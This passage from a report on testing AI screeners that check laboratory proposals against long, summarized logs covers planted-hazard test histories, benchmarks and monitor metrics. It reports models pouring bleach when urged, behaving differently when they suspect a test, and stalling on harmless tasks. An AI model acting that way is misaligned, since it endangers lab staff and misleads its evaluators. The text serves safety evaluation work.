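The second stage also needs the bottle's current state, because a flagged pair doesn't show whether someone has since emptied W7.

Checking only pairs of records that share a container, instrument or room reduces the number of comparisons. For example, 20 records concerning W7 form 190 pairs. This method misses hazards that arise between records with no shared label, so it works best alongside a hazard-led search.

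### When the screener knows something is missing

Some facts will be missing under any design, for example because a bottle is older than the log or someone left a field blank. The state record should list these facts as "unknown" and use "none" only where someone has checked. The screener can then ask the experimenter, have someone inspect the bottle, or pass the decision to a person.

All of these take time, and a rough calculation can show when the delay is worthwhile. In the W7 example, rejecting at a risk of one in 1,000 treats a burst bottle as about as bad as losing 1,000 disposals. Without any history, the risk is one in 12,000, so knowing the bottle's state is worth about 8% of a disposal, or 25 seconds if a disposal is worth five minutes of work. If the screener knows that the cap is sealed but not what the bottle contains, the risk is one in 2,500, and knowing the contents is worth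 two minutes. A one-minute look at the bottle is therefore worthwhile only in the second case. A laboratory that would want someone to look every time should choose a stricter threshold.

When the cautious bound flags a case for review, the screener should ask about the specific missing fact, such as "What is in W7, and is its cap vented?" An experimenter in a hurry will answer yes to a general question like "Is this safe?" If the experimenter is an AI agent working from its own summary, it may lack the same information as the screener. If someone is deliberately dividing a harmful project, their answer is very weak evidence that the work is safe.

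Inspection doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Looking at W7 shows whether the cap is sealed, but the contents may be harder to determine if the label is missing or wrong. In that case, the simplest choice is to put the ethanol in a clean, empty bottle.

Passing the decision to a person helps only if that person can get information the screener didn't have. AIChE's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* describes an explosion during tank cleaning. The permit for the work didn't mention that flammable liquids were present.

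Longer histories leave fewer gaps, but they also reveal unpublished work, mistakes and who made them. A state record must include the contents of W7 but not the name of whoever filled it. Rereading requires the full log, though a laboratory can keep names in a separate file and run the screener on its own computers. Theologitis and colleagues point out that their method works well with small models, which owners of sensitive data could run themselves.

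Where no law sets the retention period, a laboratory could keep each record for as long as the things it describes exist. It could delete record 212 after disposing of W7 and its contents, but keep the record of a repair for as long as the instrument exists. This limits storage without setting a fixed cutoff date. However, the laboratory might delete a record that still matters for something nobody had linked to it, such as a second bottle filled from W7.

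## How can one measure what a screener fails to see?

To measure its screener's miss rate, a laboratory has to plant known hazards in test histories and count how many the screener catches. Accidents are too rare to provide the measurement. In the invented W7 figures, a screener without the history lets one bottle burst in about 12,000 disposals. At ten disposals per working day, the first burst would take nearly five years on average.

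### What existing tests cover

Most safety tests for laboratory AI present the whole hazard at once. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests whether models recognize hazards and plan safely from the equipment operator's viewpoint. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes two tests of written biology procedures. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, each about one serious error in a procedure, and BioLP-Bench tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in 11 real protocols. The evidence in all these tests fits in one scene or document, so none of them tests whether a model can connect a proposal to an event 400 records earlier.

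Some tests follow a sequence of actions. *SafeScientist* (2025) introduced SciSafetyBench, which has 240 risky research tasks in six fields and 30 experimental tools. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used SciSafetyBench to look for harm that arises only from a combination of steps. It found 80 cases in which an older monitor approved every tool call separately but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. Its verifier, which reads each call together with all earlier ones, caught 63 of the 80, including 13 of 16 in chemistry.

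That 79% is the closest available figure to a catch rate for dangerous combinations in science. It is weak evidence about long histories, because each sequence belongs to a single task and the verifier receives the whole sequence. A language model also decided which sequences were dangerous. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its safety scores correlated fairly well with human ratings in biology and chemistry (about 0.81) but less well in physics and materials science (about 0.62).

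*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses longer chemistry tasks, but it tests whether an attacker can steer an agent toward a hazardous result, not whether a screener can connect honest records. *HINTBench* (2026) has 596 long sequences without an attacker, though they are not specifically from laboratories. Models tested on it detected risky sequences reasonably well but were much worse at locating the risky step.

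*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is the test most like W7. A model receives an ordinary instruction and either says what a robot should do or controls a simulated one. In several tasks, only the records of the vessels on the bench reveal the hazard. Alt adapted some tasks from LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models recognize laboratory hazards in text and images. In another task, the robot has to tip the day's leftovers, including bleach, into a waste beaker that holds acid washes. Across 360 runs, six current models chose to pour the bleach only 15 times, even though a simulated operator urged them to go ahead whenever they refused.

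This is encouraging for hazards that appear plainly in the records. But only one or two tasks come before the dangerous one, and the model can always access everything it needs.

None of these benchmarks spreads the parts of an ordinary hazard over hundreds of records and then shortens the history. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) comes closest in length, with criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some questions require 5 to 15 scattered pieces of evidence. The files contain no laboratory hazards, but a laboratory could build its test histories the same way.

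### Building the test histories

A good test case has parts that are harmless by themselves. W7 is a poor choice, because a chemist would refuse to add ethanol after seeing only the acid record. A chain of two transfers works better:

- Record 180: poured leftover bleach into jug J3.
- Record 655: emptied jug J3 into waste container C2, which was new and empty.
- Proposal: pour an acid rinse into C2.

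Bleach and acid release toxic chlorine gas when mixed. If the history omits record 655, the bleach still appears to be in the jug, and if it omits record 180, it doesn't show what the jug held.

Each case also needs matched harmless versions that each differ from it in one record. One version changes "bleach" to "salt water" in record 180. Another keeps the bleach but changes the container in record 655 to C5, also new and empty. A screener that raises an alarm whenever the history mentions bleach will catch the hazard, but it will also flag the harmless version with C5.

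All versions have the same proposal, so a screener can't tell them apart by guessing from the proposal. Arya had to deal with guessing separately, by having three models try the questions without the case files and excluding the 190 of 1,604 questions that at least two of them answered correctly.

The changed records should match the originals in length and style. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that raised early alarms mostly because the inserted text was longer, not because the detector had combined evidence.

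The laboratory could make the test realistic by inserting these records into copies of its own logs. But real logs may contain hazards that nobody has noticed, so a safety officer would have to investigate any alarms on the supposedly harmless versions. Arya avoids this problem by using ordinary code to set what happened, when, and what follows from it. A language model then writes the entries without changing the facts, so the right answers are known from the start.

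The test should vary the number of records in each hazard, their position, the gap between them and the method of shortening. Three values for each of the first three give 27 combinations. A laboratory with 300 hazards could assign them to the combinations at random, which gives about 100 hazards for each gap length but only about 11 for each combination. Every hazard should go through every method of shortening, so that no method gets an easier set.

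The test must include the summarizer and the search software as well as the model that makes the final judgment. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) concludes that nobody can infer the safety of a scientific agent from its underlying model, because the software around the model changes how the model behaves.

Histories that are obviously artificial could also make a screener look safer than it is. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so Alt put ordinary tasks first. Even after this change, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of runs where its reasoning showed such suspicion, compared with 39% of other runs.

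### Comparing four inputs

A miss on the shortened history doesn't reveal its cause. The screener may not know that bleach and acid react, or the summary may have dropped the jug. To find out, the laboratory can give the screener four different inputs for the same case:

1. only the necessary records
2. the full history
3. the shortened history
4. the shortened history with the missing records restored

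The results for 300 hazards, each made up of two records, might look like this. All the numbers are invented. For each input, the alarm threshold is set so that the screener flags 5% of the harmless versions.

| Input | Both records present | Hazards caught |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary records only | 100% | 95% |
| Full history | 100% | 82% |
| Summary | 28% | 27% |
| Summary with missing records restored | 100% | 79% |

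The screener misses 5% of the hazards even with nothing else to read, so these misses come from gaps in its knowledge or reasoning. The miss rate rises by 13 percentage points when the screener reads the full history, and by another 55 when it reads a summary instead. Restoring the records eliminates 52 of those 55 points. This laboratory should therefore improve its summaries, or stop relying on them, before it pays for a better screener.

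If restoring the records had raised detection to only 40%, the summary would probably contain something misleading, such as an invented entry for a rinse of C2. The laboratory would then have to correct the summary as well as add to it.

A restored record should go back in its original place, without a label. A record added at the end and marked "restored" would attract attention that it wouldn't get in normal use. As a check, the laboratory can restore an irrelevant record in some cases, since doing so shouldn't improve detection.

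Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, used a similar method to locate losses in AI memory systems. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, with random codes as answers so that a model couldn't know them from training. They first gave the model the correct item from its memory store, then the original event. When a model had written notes about the history, 80% of the lost accuracy came from writing the notes. When software searched the original text, 81% came from the search. The models were small (fewer than 10 billion parameters), so the split may differ for a current screener.

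They also checked that the test worked. Scores had to fall when they removed the memory, recover when they supplied the right evidence, and fall again as they corrupted that evidence. These checks exposed four software bugs before the main experiment. A laboratory should run the same checks, because a bug that leaks the full history into the summary condition would make the summaries look excellent.

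The benefit of restoring evidence varies widely between studies. In *MemTrace* (2026), memory systems solved an average of 16.9% of 80 questions, while a model that received the relevant evidence directly solved 82.5%. But in *MemDerive* (2026), restoring the correct evidence repaired only 39% to 65% of the memory systems' failures, and the rest occurred because the systems combined the facts wrongly. A laboratory therefore can't assume that lost records cause most of its own misses.

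### What to count

A catch rate means little without a false-positive rate, since a screener that rejects everything catches every hazard. Shortening can also raise or lower harm estimates overall, so if all four inputs share a threshold, an input that only makes the screener more cautious could appear to improve detection. The laboratory should therefore choose a false-positive rate, such as 5%, set each input's threshold to give that rate on one group of cases, and measure detection on another.

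The matched harmless versions are harder to screen than ordinary proposals because they contain most of a real hazard, so the laboratory also needs to run the screener on ordinary proposals to learn how many alarms its staff would handle. In Alt's laboratory tasks, two GPT-6 models failed to complete 32% and 41% of the harmless versions, often because they stopped to ask where to put harmless waste.

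The screener catches some hazards by luck. In the table, 72% of the summaries lack at least one necessary record, and the screener still flags about 5% of those cases, just as it flags about 5% of harmless ones. These lucky catches add nearly four percentage points to the 27%.

The laboratory should measure separately whether every part of the hazard survived shortening. Suppose 71% of the summaries in the table kept at least one of the two records. If the laboratory checked only whether each summary kept something relevant, it would count all of these as successes, although only 28% of the summaries kept enough to reveal the hazard. Searches that find one useful message but not the whole set create the same gap.

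A part counts as kept only if the summary preserves its decisive detail. It counts as lost if the summary changes "bleach" to "cleaning solution" or, in an example from *MemFail* (2026), "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts".

An alarm must also come in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, propose a measure for this, called the *harm window*. It opens when an AI agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall harmful goal. Only the first alarm counts, so the share of harmful cases with any alarm splits into three parts:

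$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{harmful}) = \rho_{\text{early}} + \rho_{\text{timed}} + \rho_{\text{late}}$$

The aim is to maximize ρ_timed, the share of first alarms inside the window, while flagging at most 10% of harmless cases.

In an accident, nobody commits to anything harmful, so a laboratory has to define when the window opens differently. For container C2, it could open when someone proposes to add the acid, because the hazard is complete only then, and close just before the person pours. An alarm at record 180 would be too early, because it would stop someone from putting bleach in a jug, which is harmless. An ordinary catch rate would still count that alarm as a success.

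If the screener reviews each proposal before any work on it begins, any alarm it raises is in time. Timing matters more for AI agents that plan and act one step at a time. *PASTABench* (2026) also tests whether a monitor stops an agent at the right point, using 1,139 multi-step cases, but it doesn't test monitors on long laboratory histories.

### Detecting omissions

Planting hazards shows how often a summarizer fails, but not what a particular summary leaves out. Two papers from November 2026 describe detectors for these omissions.

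*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary of the hospital stay. The training data came from 5,000 past admissions that clinicians had summarized. For a new AI-written summary, the trained model selects the 100 sentences from the notes that a clinician would most likely include. A language model then checks which of them the summary doesn't cover.

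Two clinicians reviewed the detector's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 real omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 when a general-purpose language model judged the importance of every sentence. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 omissions per summary with the detector and 0.68 with the general-purpose model. Screening a summary cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

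Many of the suggestions were useful, but these results don't show what share of all omissions the detector found. To measure that share, the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission.

A laboratory could train a similar detector on its old project reports. The detector would probably flag a summary that left out a failed reaction or an injury, but not one that left out W7's new cap, because scientists rarely mention caps in the reports it was trained on.

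The model also evaluates sentences almost entirely one at a time. Letting it use the rest of the admission raised its AUC only from 0.825 to 0.828. Evaluating sentences separately may be enough to predict what clinicians write, but it could miss the importance of the cap, which matters only because of the acid. Accident investigations would be better training data because investigators record minor steps that turned out to matter, but most laboratories have very few such investigations.

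Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, don't rely on anyone's sense of importance. They change one fact in the source and measure how much less likely the existing summary becomes:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

Here S is the summary, X is the source, X′ is the source with the changed fact, and ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model gives to each token of the summary. Suppose X′ changes W7's sealed cap to a vented one. A summary that says "W7 now has a sealed cap" should become much less likely. A summary that says "Routine waste handling" should remain about as likely, which suggests that it omitted the cap.

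On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained a certain fact, the method reached an AUC of 0.764 to 0.825, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts reached 0.640. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affected the score. After a correction for this, the AUC for a single changed fact fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

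Someone also has to name the fact to check, so the method is suitable for planted hazards, where the laboratory knows the fact, but not for finding a cap that nobody has thought about. A more direct check for planted hazards is to summarize both the harmful and the harmless history and compare the screener's harm estimates. If the two estimates are the same, the decisive fact either didn't survive the summary or had no effect on the screener's estimate.

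### How many test cases?

Suppose the screener catches all of 300 planted hazards. Its true miss rate p could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. One miss in 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the laboratory would need about 3,000 trials without a miss.

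Repeating a case doesn't create an independent trial. If the 300 trials consist of 30 hazards with ten versions each, and the screener handles all versions of a hazard alike, they count as only 30. Even if the screener missed none, its true miss rate could then be as high as 9.5%. Alt collected 11,480 runs, from single chat answers to simulated robot control, but based its statistics on the 11 tasks because runs of the same task resemble each other. With 11 independent hazards and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 24%.

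The false-positive rate is uncertain too. If the screener flags 15 of 300 harmless versions (5%), the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

Reading the full history for 300 hazards and one harmless version of each takes about 180 million input tokens, or $1,800 at $10 per million. Writing 300 distinct hazards will probably take more effort than running the test. A laboratory could begin with published accident reports and its own near misses, and keep some cases secret from the screener's developers.

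The 1% limit also applies only to hazards like those in the test. If safety officers write all the cases, they will include hazards they already know, and a screener that checks for a list of known hazards will do well. To test for less obvious hazards, the laboratory could ask people from other fields to write cases, or base cases on accidents that surprised the investigators.
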